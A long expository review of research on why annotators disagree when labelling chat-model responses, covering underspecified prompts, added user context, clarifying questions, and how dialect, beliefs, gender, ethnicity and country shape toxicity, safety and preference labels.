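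Guerdan and colleagues instead propose letting annotators mark every option they consider reasonable, which would separate these two cases. Annotators could also mark both "A is better" and "B is better" to show that the winner depends on something the prompt leaves out, whereas a tie only means that the two responses are equally good.

### Coding disputed labels by cause

The entry for ambiguity and missing context in Chakraborty and colleagues' list of causes draws on *Why Don’t You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023), a study of offensive language. The study used tweets about covid-19, the US presidential election and Black Lives Matter, each of which five crowdworkers had labelled as offensive or not. A linguist read 2,574 tweets on which the crowdworkers had disagreed and assigned each disagreement a likely cause.

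Sandri and colleagues distinguished ambiguity from missing information. Ambiguity covers sarcasm, metaphor and other wording that people can read in two ways, such as "Trump is a walking petri dish". Missing information covers tweets that depend on absent context, such as "Wtaf, a farce in three parts:" without the rest of its thread. One linguist identified the most likely cause of each disagreement, attributing 66% to subjectivity, 20% to ambiguity, 14% to missing information and under 0.5% to careless labelling. About 40% of the tweets had more than one cause, and the most common combination was subjectivity with missing information. A second linguist coded 200 of the tweets, and agreement between the two had a kappa of 0.591.

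These shares depend heavily on how the linguist identified each cause. Xu and Jurgens observe that Sandri and colleagues inferred personal bias from the tweet itself, for instance when its topic was divisive. Under that rule, a careless label on a tweet about Donald Trump could easily be mistaken for a subjective one. The mix of causes was also almost the same whether a tweet split the crowdworkers four to one or three to two, so the coded cause is little help in predicting how deeply a tweet divides people.

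Zhang and colleagues did a similar audit of preference labels, using MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, built MultiPref while developing a method for deciding which comparisons to send to people and which to a language model. It took prompts from various open sources and hired fluent English speakers through Prolific, a website where people do paid research tasks. Zhang and colleagues count 189 annotators with about 225 comparisons each, though the released data has 227 identifiers. For each comparison, annotators either declared a tie or marked one response as slightly or significantly better.

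Zhang and colleagues used about 12,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, including those NVIDIA had filtered out, with an average of about 75 pairs per annotator. Diverging preferences made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. But comparisons where annotators significantly preferred opposite responses were more common in HelpSteer2, at 15% of all comparisons versus 11% in MultiPref.

Zhang and colleagues developed their list of causes by reading 100 randomly chosen disputed comparisons from each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Three of them then independently coded 50 new comparisons from each dataset, and could assign several causes to one comparison. Although the three had worked on the same list, they often disagreed about why the annotators had disagreed. Their kappa was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and their alpha was 0.68 and 0.62. Kappa counts only identical sets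 of causes as agreement, while alpha gives partial credit for overlapping sets.

| Cause | A disputed comparison | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | A terminal or a character for the PostgreSQL prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 356 or 53 words on whether gold or silver makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings in a comparison of two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
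| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | A more or less technical explanation of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Rejecting or answering a question about physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Declining or attempting a sum written in garbled characters | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Designing a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
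| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | A wrong algorithm in answer to a question about number theory | 14% | 24% |

The shares in each column add up to about 160% because many comparisons have more than one cause. Underspecified tasks are a cause of about a fifth of the disputes, roughly half as many as verbosity. Even if the shares rest on 100 comparisons per dataset, a share of 20% has a margin of error of about eight points, so most of the differences between the two columns could be chance. The gap in safety and refusals is too large to be chance and probably reflects the prompts, since MultiPref includes some from the "harmless" part of Anthropic's public dataset.

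Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from "individual predilections rather than annotator errors", but their coding could hardly have shown otherwise, because it has no category for a careless label. The errors in the table are mistakes in the responses, which some annotators missed or thought unimportant. If an annotator had clicked at random between the long and short answers about the necklace, the coders would have attributed any disagreement that resulted to verbosity. Almost any two responses differ in length, format or tone, so coders can nearly always find a plausible cause. The audit covered only disputed comparisons. Coding some undisputed ones as well would have shown how often the same differences occur without causing disagreement.

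The figure for underspecified tasks may also be too low. Zhang and colleagues used that category when each response addressed a different valid reading of the request. They classed disagreements about length, format and technical level as style, and attributed them mainly to individual taste. But Malaviya and colleagues list length, format, level of detail and the user's expertise among the things that queries commonly leave out. If the person asking about Schrödinger's cat had mentioned being a physics student, some of the disagreement over complexity might have disappeared. Zhang and colleagues can't tell a difference of taste from two different guesses about the user, because they worked from the text and did not ask the annotators for their reasons.

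de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, did ask. They had 300 people judge 1,000 comparisons from the "helpful" part of Anthropic's dataset, three people to each, and pick a reason after every choice. Agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.25, and its link with the reasons people gave fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The reasons on offer were "More Helpful", "More Accurate", "More Concise", "Less Harmful" and "Other". The task was to choose the more helpful response, so the first option explains little, and an annotator could pick it whether they meant informative, supportive or actionable.

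One study blurred the text on screen and revealed it only under the mouse pointer, to record what people read. Annotators went back to the prompt in 26% of trials. In the rest, anyone who had misread the request was unlikely to find out. Annotators who disagreed were more likely to go back and forth between the responses, and they read a little more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315 for those who agreed. That looks more like hesitation than a clash of firm preferences, although the difference is small.

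### Supplying the missing context

Malaviya and colleagues tested what happens when annotators are given the missing context instead of having to guess it. Language models wrote up to ten follow-up questions for each of the 1,881 queries that needed context, along with a set of possible answers to each question. For example, a query about coffee might be paired with "Do you have hypertension?", and a request for a Swiss holiday plan with a question about the budget. The researchers asked 251 people to check a sample, and by majority vote they judged about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic. GPT-4o then chose a consistent set of answers, one per question, to describe an imaginary user with, for example, a small budget and an interest in museums.

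The main experiment used three pairs of chat models and 100 queries for each pair. In the first condition, neither the models nor the annotators had context. In the second, the models answered without context, but the annotators saw it before judging. In the third, both had it. Three people judged each comparison in each condition, which gave 2,700 judgements. Agreement is the average share of judgements that match the most common one, so a unanimous choice scores 100% and a two-to-one split scores 67%.

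| Models compared | Who had the context | Agreement | First model won | Second model won | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | Nobody | 70.7% | 40% | 49% | 11% |
| | Annotators | 75.0% | 41% | 51% | 9% |
| | Annotators and models | 76.0% | 53% | 33% | 14% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | Nobody | 66.0% | 59% | 38% | 4% |
| | Annotators | 71.3% | 46% | 36% | 18% |
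| | Annotators and models | 74.7% | 56% | 24% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | Nobody | 71.3% | 39% | 54% | 7% |
| | Annotators | 74.0% | 37% | 50% | 13% |
| | Annotators and models | 74.3% | 49% | 34% | 16% |

Agreement was higher than in the no-context condition in all six comparisons, by between 3 and 9 points, but only the largest rise was statistically significant. A five-point rise is equivalent to about 15 in every 100 pairs of responses going from a two-to-one split to a unanimous choice. Agreement was very low to begin with. Three people choosing at random between two responses would average 75% on this measure, or 63% if a tie were a third, equally likely option.

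Some of the gain in agreement may come from the evaluation procedure rather than the context. Annotators who were given the context checked each response against every follow-up answer before giving an overall preference. They therefore had a shared checklist as well as a description of the user, and a checklist can raise agreement by making annotators judge by the same criteria. A control group that read the same context but skipped the checking step could have separated the two effects.

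When people judged the same responses with and without context, the same model won in all three pairs. The paper's headline finding is that context can "flip benchmark rankings", but two of the rankings reversed only when the models had the context too, and so wrote different responses. Those reversals show that some models use information about a user better than others, but not that annotators had misjudged the original responses.

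Language models that judged the same comparisons reacted much more strongly to the context than people did. It reversed their ranking in all three pairs, even when the responses stayed the same. The models also almost stopped declaring ties, while people declared them more often in five of the six comparisons. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that the language models check mechanically whether a response meets each requirement, which magnifies small differences. A developer who used only language models to measure the effect of context would overestimate how much it matters to people.

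That caution applies to a later study, *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026), which had language models judge answers to coding problems from the point of view of four kinds of programmer. On the original problems, GPT-5.1 beat the smaller GPT-OSS-20B in 3% of comparisons when the judge played a beginner and 91% when it played an advanced programmer. Rewording the problems without personalising them barely changed these figures (6% and 93%). When the problems were rewritten to suit each programmer, the figures were 77% for the beginner and 58% for the advanced programmer.

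Those are very large swings for a task where tests can check whether the code works. However, each profile gave the judge both the programmer's situation and the qualities the programmer looks for in an answer, and the results can't show which of the two changed the winner.

Together, the audit and Malaviya and colleagues' experiment suggest that unclear requests cause a substantial minority of the disagreement among annotators. Large effects appear when language models act as judges or when the description of the user includes a standard of quality, but neither case is good evidence about people who read an ordinary prompt.

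### Adding context, asking the user and clarifying first

The most direct remedy is to collect the context along with the label. Pitis and colleagues show mathematically what a reward model stands to gain. Call the difference between two responses' rewards the gap. Then

error in the gap ≤ error when the context is right + change in the gap from guessing the context wrongly

The first term is small if the reward model judges responses accurately when given the context, and the second is zero if there is no uncertainty about the context. Adding detail to the context does not always help. If the context were "the preferred response is A", the first term would vanish, but guessing that context would be as hard as the original problem. The most useful context is general enough to apply to many comparisons and specific enough to determine which response is better.

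To test whether reward models use context, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which changing the context reverses which of two responses is better. In one example, two essays argue that pineapple belongs on pizza. The essay with nutritional and historical facts is better under one criterion, and the essay on the economics of the food industry is better under another. Existing reward models did better with context than without it but sometimes failed to use it fully, and training on the new examples greatly improved them. A short user profile could help with many different comparisons, and the researchers could infer a good one from 16 to 32 of that user's choices.

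In these experiments and in Malaviya and colleagues' work, language models invented the context. Invented context is adequate for testing whether a chat model can adapt to a vegan or a beginner. But it doesn't show how many of the people who send a given request are vegans or beginners, which a developer needs to know when the request arrives without context. Adding context also multiplies the work, because one comparison becomes several, each with its own imaginary user.

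People who judge responses to their own prompts don't have to invent the missing context, because they know why they asked. Many already compare models this way. Itzhak and colleagues surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical users, and 82% had tried out models with their own prompts or tasks. But users may not notice a factual mistake in an answer to a question they couldn't answer themselves. The method also makes disagreement hard to study because, as in PRISM, only one person can judge each response as the one who asked.

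People's judgements can be inconsistent even when they don't have to guess what someone else wants. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* chose the answer they would prefer to receive. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Any comparison between a user and an outside annotator has to allow for this inconsistency.

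A chat model can also ask what the user meant. To the PostgreSQL prompt, it could reply, "Do you want a terminal to type into, or a character to talk to?" Ordinary preference labels may discourage this, because when an annotator compares a question with a finished answer, only the answer is an attempt at the task. Zhang and colleagues found a bias against clarifying questions in language-model judges. On underspecified prompts, responses that covered several interpretations scored 8.48 out of 10 on average, while responses that asked for clarification scored 6.94. In WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests, they found six underspecified prompts where one model had replied with a question, and five of those six replies lost.

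*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) proposes delaying the label by a turn. Each annotator has a particular interpretation of the request in mind, answers the chat model's question if there is one, and then judges whether the final response fits that interpretation. The label favors the initial response, either an answer or a question, that leads to the most satisfied annotators. Suppose seven of ten annotators want a terminal and three want a character. Answering at once with a terminal satisfies seven, while a question that leads to the right answer for each person satisfies all ten. If all ten wanted a terminal, the two approaches would tie, and the direct answer would be preferred so that the model does not learn to ask needless questions.

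Of the three remedies, only this one lets annotators who interpret a request differently prefer the same response. But it gives little weight to the user's time. Under these rules, annotators would prefer a clarifying question even if it helped only one user in ten and the other nine might have preferred an immediate answer.

### Disagreement with the context fixed

Annotators still disagree a good deal when they have context. In Malaviya and colleagues' study, agreement was only 74% to 76% even when both the annotators and the models had it. Agreement was higher, at 77% to 83%, on comparisons where one response met more of the user's stated requirements than the other. Those comparisons are easier by construction, and people still differed on some of them, perhaps because they weighted the requirements differently or cared about something the user had not listed.

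Annotators who can see what the user needed often have no preference between answers. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), a study of when a chat model should ask for clarification, eight annotators compared final answers alongside the background information for each question. They called the answers equally good in 39 of 96 comparisons. Without the option of a tie, they would have had to pick a winner in those 39 comparisons, and many of their choices might have looked like disagreement if other people had judged the same pairs.

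Annotators can also agree on which of a user's wishes apply to a request and still disagree about what counts as a good reply. In a check of the test cases for *PairPref*, two annotators read 400 situations and decided whether a preference the user had expressed earlier was relevant to the new request. They gave the same answer 99.25% of the time, with a kappa of 0.985, but agreed less consistently when they then marked which of four candidate replies were acceptable. The researchers had revised these situations, so agreement on relevance would probably be lower for ordinary prompts.

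*BenchPreS* (2026), a benchmark of when chat models should apply a user's remembered preferences, found the same thing with formal messages. Three annotators judged whether following each preference would be appropriate, and the benchmark kept only the unanimous cases. One type of excluded case was a user's preference for a distinctive formatting style. Some annotators could think the style made a formal message easier to read, while others could think it was out of place. They would all know what kind of message it was and who had asked for it, so more detail would settle the disagreement only if it included how the recipient feels about such formatting.

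## Differences between social groups and cultures

Annotators can agree on what a request means and who sent it, and still prefer different replies because of their upbringing, beliefs or experiences. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chat model, "I'm struggling with a loss." One reply is about the support of faith, and another is about how healing takes time. A religious annotator may prefer the first reply and a secular annotator the second.

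### How background reaches a label

Experience affects which harms people notice. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to wait. Of the American annotators who judged it, 70% of the 23 who were Black called the conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 who were White. Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of racial violence made Black annotators more sensitive to the phrase. Someone who doesn't connect the phrase with murder sees only a friendly goodbye. The researchers picked this conversation out of 350 as an illustration, and chance alone could produce a gap this wide in a few of them, so the example shows how experience might change a label but not how often it does.

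People also differ in how much bluntness or swearing they accept. If a user says they have failed another driving test and a chat model replies with a list of likely mistakes, one annotator may find the reply refreshingly direct, while another may find it rude even though they agree with every item.

Annotators' political views matter most when a response takes a side or refuses to answer. An annotator who thinks speech should be free even when it offends will tend to see a refusal as a failure, while one who thinks hateful speech injures its targets may see the same refusal as good judgement.

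Annotators can misunderstand text written in a dialect they don't know. African American English, a group of dialects that many Black Americans speak, has its own grammar and vocabulary, and a reader unfamiliar with it may mistake a friendly word for an insult.

Developers need to respond to these differences in different ways. Information about the dialect can correct a misreading, and the Black annotators in the lynching example may have noticed a harm that a majority vote would hide. But more information will not settle whether a grieving stranger should hear about faith.

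### Dialect and belief in early toxicity labels

Researchers first measured many of these effects in labels for toxic language on social media. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that markers of African American English correlated with toxicity labels in several widely used datasets. Models trained on those labels learned this correlation and were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English or its author identified as African American. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found bias against African American English in all five.

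Such a correlation could arise if the tweets in the two dialects differed in content, so Sap, Card and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they told annotators the likely dialect of a tweet. Those annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a paper on automated moderation, concludes that part of the problem lies in the annotation rather than the text. The annotators who were told the dialect may have understood the tweets better, although some may have become reluctant to criticise a tweet they thought was by a Black author.

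Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, then studied who gives such labels and what they believe. They asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five were harmless posts in African American English, and five contained swearing that insulted nobody. The researchers also measured seven attitudes, including support for unrestricted speech and agreement with racist statements.

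For the anti-Black posts, beliefs mattered more than race. Annotators who scored higher on the scale of racist beliefs tended to rate the posts as less offensive (r = −0.51), and these scores account for about 26% of the variation between people. More conservative annotators also tended to give lower ratings (r = −0.37), with conservatism accounting for about 14% of the variation. Black annotators gave the posts an average offensiveness rating of 3.85 out of 5 and White annotators 3.59, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations. Women found them more offensive than men did, by 0.32 standard deviations. The researchers found no significant difference between Black and White annotators in how racist they thought the posts were.

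The results for dialect were much weaker. Annotators with more racist beliefs rated the posts in African American English as more racist, but the correlation was only 0.09. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, Black and White annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found these posts (the gap was 0.14 standard deviations). However, only about 83 annotators were Black, so the margin of error includes a gap as large as the one for the anti-Black posts.

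The posts with swearing come closest of the three to testing politeness norms. People with more traditional values found them more offensive (a correlation of 0.25), as did conservatives (0.17) and people who believe there is one correct way to use English (0.11).

In a second study, 173 annotators rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post, which is closer to how developers usually collect labels. Annotators with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive, but race, gender and politics were not significantly associated with those ratings. Conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive (coefficient 0.14) and more racist (0.21).

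These studies asked people for their own reactions, so a developer who gives annotators a detailed definition of toxicity may get smaller differences. However, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues note that some datasets biased against African American English had used such definitions.

### Safety ratings of chatbot conversations

Most datasets have too few annotators per item to compare groups. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) was designed to fix this for chatbot conversations, using ones in which people had deliberately tried to provoke an unsafe reply. In one part of the study, 123 annotators rated the same 350 conversations. They were Americans from three generations and four ethnic groups, and the researchers aimed for equal numbers in each combination. The researchers later removed 19 annotators for careless work.

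Each annotator answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, on topics such as hatred, misinformation and political controversy. A single "yes" counted as rating the conversation unsafe. Under this rule, the remaining 104 annotators rated conversations unsafe 33% of the time. The rule can turn a slight difference in strictness into a large difference in ratings. If the answers were independent, someone who said "yes" to 2% of the questions would rate 28% of conversations unsafe, and someone who said "yes" to 3% would rate 39% unsafe.

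The annotators were also more lenient than Google's safety experts. The expert label differed from the annotators' majority vote on 34% of the conversations. On 30% of all conversations, the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". A developer who chooses between expert labels and majority votes is therefore partly choosing between a company's safety guidelines and the public's reactions.

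Homan and colleagues combined these ratings with ratings that people in the United States and India gave to another 990 conversations, for a total of 252 annotators and about 101,000 ratings. They used a multilevel model, which separates differences between groups from the effects of individual annotators and conversations. The model also estimates the probability that each difference exists and that it is large.

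Ethnicity alone had no clear effect, except in a mixed category of seven people. There was an 89% probability that women and men differed, but only a 38% probability that the difference was large. Differences were clearer when the researchers considered ethnicity and gender together. South Asian women were more likely than White annotators to call a conversation unsafe, while East Asian women were less likely, with odds 53.5% lower than those of White men. If White men called 12% of conversations unsafe, East Asian women would call about 6% unsafe. Women were stricter than men in some ethnic groups and more lenient in others, so averaging over all women hides much of the difference.

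Some of these estimates are based on very few people. The data include only 24 East Asian annotators of either gender, and 10 Indigenous annotators. The model estimates that Indigenous annotators call 20% of benign conversations and 53% of extremely harmful ones unsafe, a rise of 33 points, compared with 11 for White annotators. Education made little difference in most groups. Indigenous annotators without a college education seemed stricter than those with one, with an odds ratio of 3.12, but the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, which includes 1, meaning no difference.

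The model also has no term for country, although many of the South Asian annotators probably lived in India. A difference that the paper attributes to ethnicity may therefore partly reflect where people live. Age had a strong effect, with safety ratings changing by about 35% from each generation to the next, but the paper contradicts itself on the direction. According to its results section, older people gave fewer "safe" ratings, but according to its discussion, younger people were more likely to answer "unsafe".

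### What "18% less toxic" means

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared ratings by 1,095 people from the United States and Germany. Each participant scored five responses for toxicity, stereotypical bias, sensitivity, emotional awareness and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. German participants read machine translations that a native speaker had checked.

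The researchers used only prompts about gender, so that differences in topic would not be mistaken for differences between people. They also used a model without safety training and sometimes told it to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. One prompt was a question about why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid", and the model answered as if they were. Men and women might well differ more about such material than about a recipe or code.

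The researchers fitted a mixed ordinal regression to separate the effects of gender, age, politics, ethnicity and country. This is a multilevel model that predicts which of several ordered answers a person will give. For this analysis, they reduced the five-point scale to three answers: disagree, neutral and agree. The table shows odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

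| Groups compared | Toxicity | Stereotypical bias | Sensitivity | Emotional awareness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men with women | 0.82* | 0.79* | 1.07 | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| Conservatives with liberals | 0.94 | 1.04 | 1.28* | 1.27* | 1.00 |
| Black with White participants | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.58* | 1.44* | 1.11 |
| Ages 51–60 with ages 18–30 | 0.91 | 1.03 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.59* |
| Germany with the United States | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.08 | 0.86 |

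The paper's abstract states that men rated responses "18% less toxic" than women did. That figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.82, so it is a change in odds, not in the toxicity score or the share of responses that people called toxic. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If women agreed that a response was toxic 50% of the time, men would agree about 45% of the time, and if women agreed 30% of the time, men would agree about 26% of the time. The largest odds ratio in the table for ethnicity, 1.58, would raise agreement from 50% to about 61%.

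Ali and colleagues link Black participants' higher ratings to earlier work on how closely Black Americans attend to emotional nuance in AI responses. But closer attention could equally have lowered the ratings, because careful readers also notice insincerity. A general tendency to agree with statements does not explain the difference well either, since Black and White participants gave almost the same ratings for toxicity and bias.

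Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities. The odds ratio for sensitivity was 0.98, though one might have expected a difference if the stereotype that Germans are much more tolerant of directness were true. The result for age is odd, because people over 60 did not differ significantly from the youngest group in how helpful they found the responses. Something other than age may distinguish the 94 participants in their fifties.

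The regression makes 14 group comparisons for each of five qualities. Of these 70 comparisons, 7 were significant, and about 3 or 4 would be expected to be significant by chance. Three results would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons: the gender gap in stereotypical bias, the ethnic gap in sensitivity and the age gap in helpfulness. The gender gap in toxicity, which the abstract lists first among group differences, is not one of them.

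Many of the other comparisons involved small groups, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that no difference exists. The 23 participants of Middle Eastern or North African background had the same odds ratio for emotional awareness as Black participants (1.44), but their result was not significant.

Ali and colleagues also report that participants disagreed in 85.3% of cases. They counted a case as disagreement if the ratings of a response differed at all on the original five-point scale, so a split between "agree" and "strongly agree" counted as much as a split between opposite answers. An average of 3.1 people rated each response. If three people each chose "agree" or "strongly agree" with equal probability, they would disagree by this definition 75% of the time. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the figure about how often people held opposing views.

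### When a group difference changes the winner

In DICES and the study by Ali and colleagues, annotators rated one response at a time, whereas a preference label depends on how two responses compare. If men rated every response slightly less toxic than women did, by the same amount each time, both groups would still rank the responses in the same order and give the same preference labels.

The difference matters when it applies to only one of the two responses, as when an annotator compares a crude joke with a polite refusal. Even then, its effect may be small. In the Bradley–Terry formula, an odds ratio of 0.82 corresponds to a change of about 0.2 in the reward gap, so if women were evenly divided between the joke and the refusal, about 55% of men would prefer the joke. This conversion is rough because people also weigh qualities other than toxicity, but it suggests that an average difference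 of this size explains few opposing labels. Larger effects would have to come from particular subjects, such as religion or abortion, on which groups want different responses.

### Free choice of topic in PRISM

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected ratings of chat model answers from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants had 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023. Each person was asked to have two conversations about anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". All participants spoke English, and despite the range of birth countries, the sample was disproportionately White, Western and educated.

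People's backgrounds had some influence on what they discussed. Women and non-binary people talked about gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, older people talked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. After controlling for the type of conversation, 11% of the associations between identity and topic were significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Still, people from varied backgrounds discussed each topic.

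The researchers then ranked the 21 models by how often each beat the others, both overall and in particular regions. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among participants in the United States, the 7-billion-parameter Llama model was seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model was seven places higher in Africa. These are large moves. However, they are the biggest of many, and the ranking was also unstable when the researchers drew 100 participants at random, so some of the regional movement is probably due to chance.

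Differences between groups may also come from the topics they ask about. Suppose two groups have the same tastes, and both prefer model A to model B 70% of the time for recipes and 40% of the time for abortion. If 80% of one group's questions are about recipes and the rest are about abortion, that group will prefer A in 64% of its conversations. If only 20% of the other group's questions are about recipes, the figure will be 46%. The groups will appear to favour different models, although they would agree about any given question.

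PRISM shows that the models' success depends on topic. Zephyr, a small open model, did very well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in the unguided ones, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Kirk and colleagues reduced this effect by using only participants who had equal numbers of each type of conversation. But two people who choose a controversial subject can still ask about very different things, such as abortion and a local election.

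The researchers also looked for people who had happened to ask the same question. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked some version of "Does God exist?" People's preferences still differed when the question was the same, so topic cannot account for all the variation. But participants did not all see the same answers, and groups this small cannot show whether religion made the difference.

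### Choosing one model for everyone

Kirk and colleagues also tested what happens when a narrow group chooses a model for everyone else. They repeatedly drew groups of 100 people from their American sample, found the model each group rated highest, and calculated how well it suited the rest of the population. Some groups were representative, and others were all male, all White or all aged 45 or over.

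When only men chose, the results for the American population as a whole were worse than when a representative sample chose. The men's choices were no more likely than the representative sample's to exceed any given level of satisfaction. When only White people chose, the average for the whole population was slightly better, but people who were not White were worse off. Smaller samples also led to worse choices, even when the researchers drew them from the whole population.

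Even the most popular model in the American sample received the highest rating only 45% of the time when participants saw it beside three others, compared with the 25% expected if people had chosen at random. Its share could only have been lower against all 20 other models at once. These figures do not measure disagreement between social groups, because people within a group also differ, and one person may prefer different models for different questions.

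### The same prompts in five countries

The clearest way to avoid differences in topic is to show everyone the same prompts and replies. Zhang, Milli and colleagues did this with 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample in each country. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice or help with writing, and professional translators translated the prompts and replies into the local languages. Each participant saw 20 prompts and chose among four replies to each.

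Most of the prompts tested one of two dimensions on which earlier surveys had found that values differ around the world. The first runs from religion and tradition to reason and social change, and the second from economic and physical security to individual freedom. For each prompt, participants could choose a reply favoring either side, a balanced reply or the default reply of a Llama model. The researchers gave people a score between 0 and 1 on each dimension, leaving out choices of the default reply.

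In all five countries, the average was close to "balanced", but many people leaned clearly towards one side or the other. The study's main finding is therefore variety within countries, and the similar averages make very large gaps between countries unlikely. The amount of variety is less certain because each score was based on only about seven choices, if the two dimensions had equal numbers of prompts. Someone who picked at random among the three written replies could easily get any score from 0.2 to 0.8, so part of the spread is noise.

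*GRASP* (2023) also found that region alone did not predict agreement. Its method compares how much members of a group agree with one another and with outsiders. In one table of ten groups that combine region with age or gender, no group's members agreed with one another significantly more than with outsiders, and in three groups they agreed significantly less.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues also gave the prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models scored on the secular and individualist side, and only 41% of people scored at least as far in that direction on both dimensions. Noise in people's scores affects the exact percentage but does not explain why the models leaned the same way.

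This matters for preference labels because developers usually ask people to choose between replies that models wrote. When the researchers generated sets of four replies in the ordinary way, on average only 15% of the sets included a reply that expressed traditional values, and 30% included one that emphasised security. A religious annotator who wants the grieving user to hear about faith often can't express that preference, because none of the replies mentions it. Religious and secular annotators may then agree on the best of four secular replies, and the dataset will make them look more alike than they are. When the researchers asked a model to write four replies with diverse values in one go, the shares rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for security.

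The language of the conversation also changes the replies that annotators choose between. The models leaned the same way, but less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some produced more traditional replies in Hindi. If a developer collects labels on Hindi replies in India and English replies in the United States, a difference between the labels may come from the replies rather than the annotators. Using language models as annotators would not make the labels neutral. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) found that four models' labels for harmful content consistently diverged from those of some demographic groups.

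Zhang, Milli and colleagues used the more varied replies to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators chose among four replies to either their own prompts or ones the researchers supplied. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts, so researchers can compare groups on identical material, which PRISM does not allow. For 44% of the comparisons, annotators also explained their choice in writing. These explanations could show whether someone chose the religious reply to a grieving user for its religious content or because it sounded kinder.

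## How far background predicts one person's judgement

Suppose 1,000 religious and 1,000 secular annotators choose between the two replies to the grieving user, and 55% of the religious annotators choose the reply about faith, compared with 45% of the secular ones. If religion made no difference, fewer than one in 100,000 such studies would show a gap that wide. But someone who guessed each person's choice from their religion would be right only 55% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. Two religious annotators would agree 50.5% of the time, compared with 49.5% for a religious and a secular annotator.

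Assuming that a person shares the average view of their group is called the ecological fallacy. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues trace the idea to a 1950 paper by Robinson and warn that researchers can easily make this mistake when studying annotators.

Two groups can also have the same average rating when the members of one disagree much more than the members of the other. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives an example in which four men and four women rated an angry Reddit comment about laws that restrict what women can do with their bodies. The scale had five steps, from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive". All four men chose the second or third step. Two of the women chose the lowest, one the middle and one the highest. The two groups had the same average, but only one woman's rating was close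 to it.

Researchers have several ways to measure how much background matters, and the 55/45 split looks large on some of them and tiny on others.

| Measure | What it captures | Result for the 55/45 split |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical significance | Whether chance could easily produce the gap | Less than 1 in 100,000 |
| Explained variance | The share of the variation in choices that religion accounts for | 1% |
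| Cramér's V | The strength of the link, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect) | 0.10 |
| Accuracy for one person | How often a guess based on religion is right | 55% |
| Accuracy for a group | How often most of 1,000 religious annotators would choose the reply about faith | 99.9% |

With 100 people in each group instead of 1,000, the gap would no longer be statistically significant, but religion would still explain 1% of the variance. Explained variance can also make a difference sound smaller than it is. When two equal-sized groups lean in opposite directions by the same amount, the explained variance is the square of the gap between them. If 66% of one group and 34% of the other choose the same answer, the gap is 0.32, and group membership explains only about 10% of the variance.

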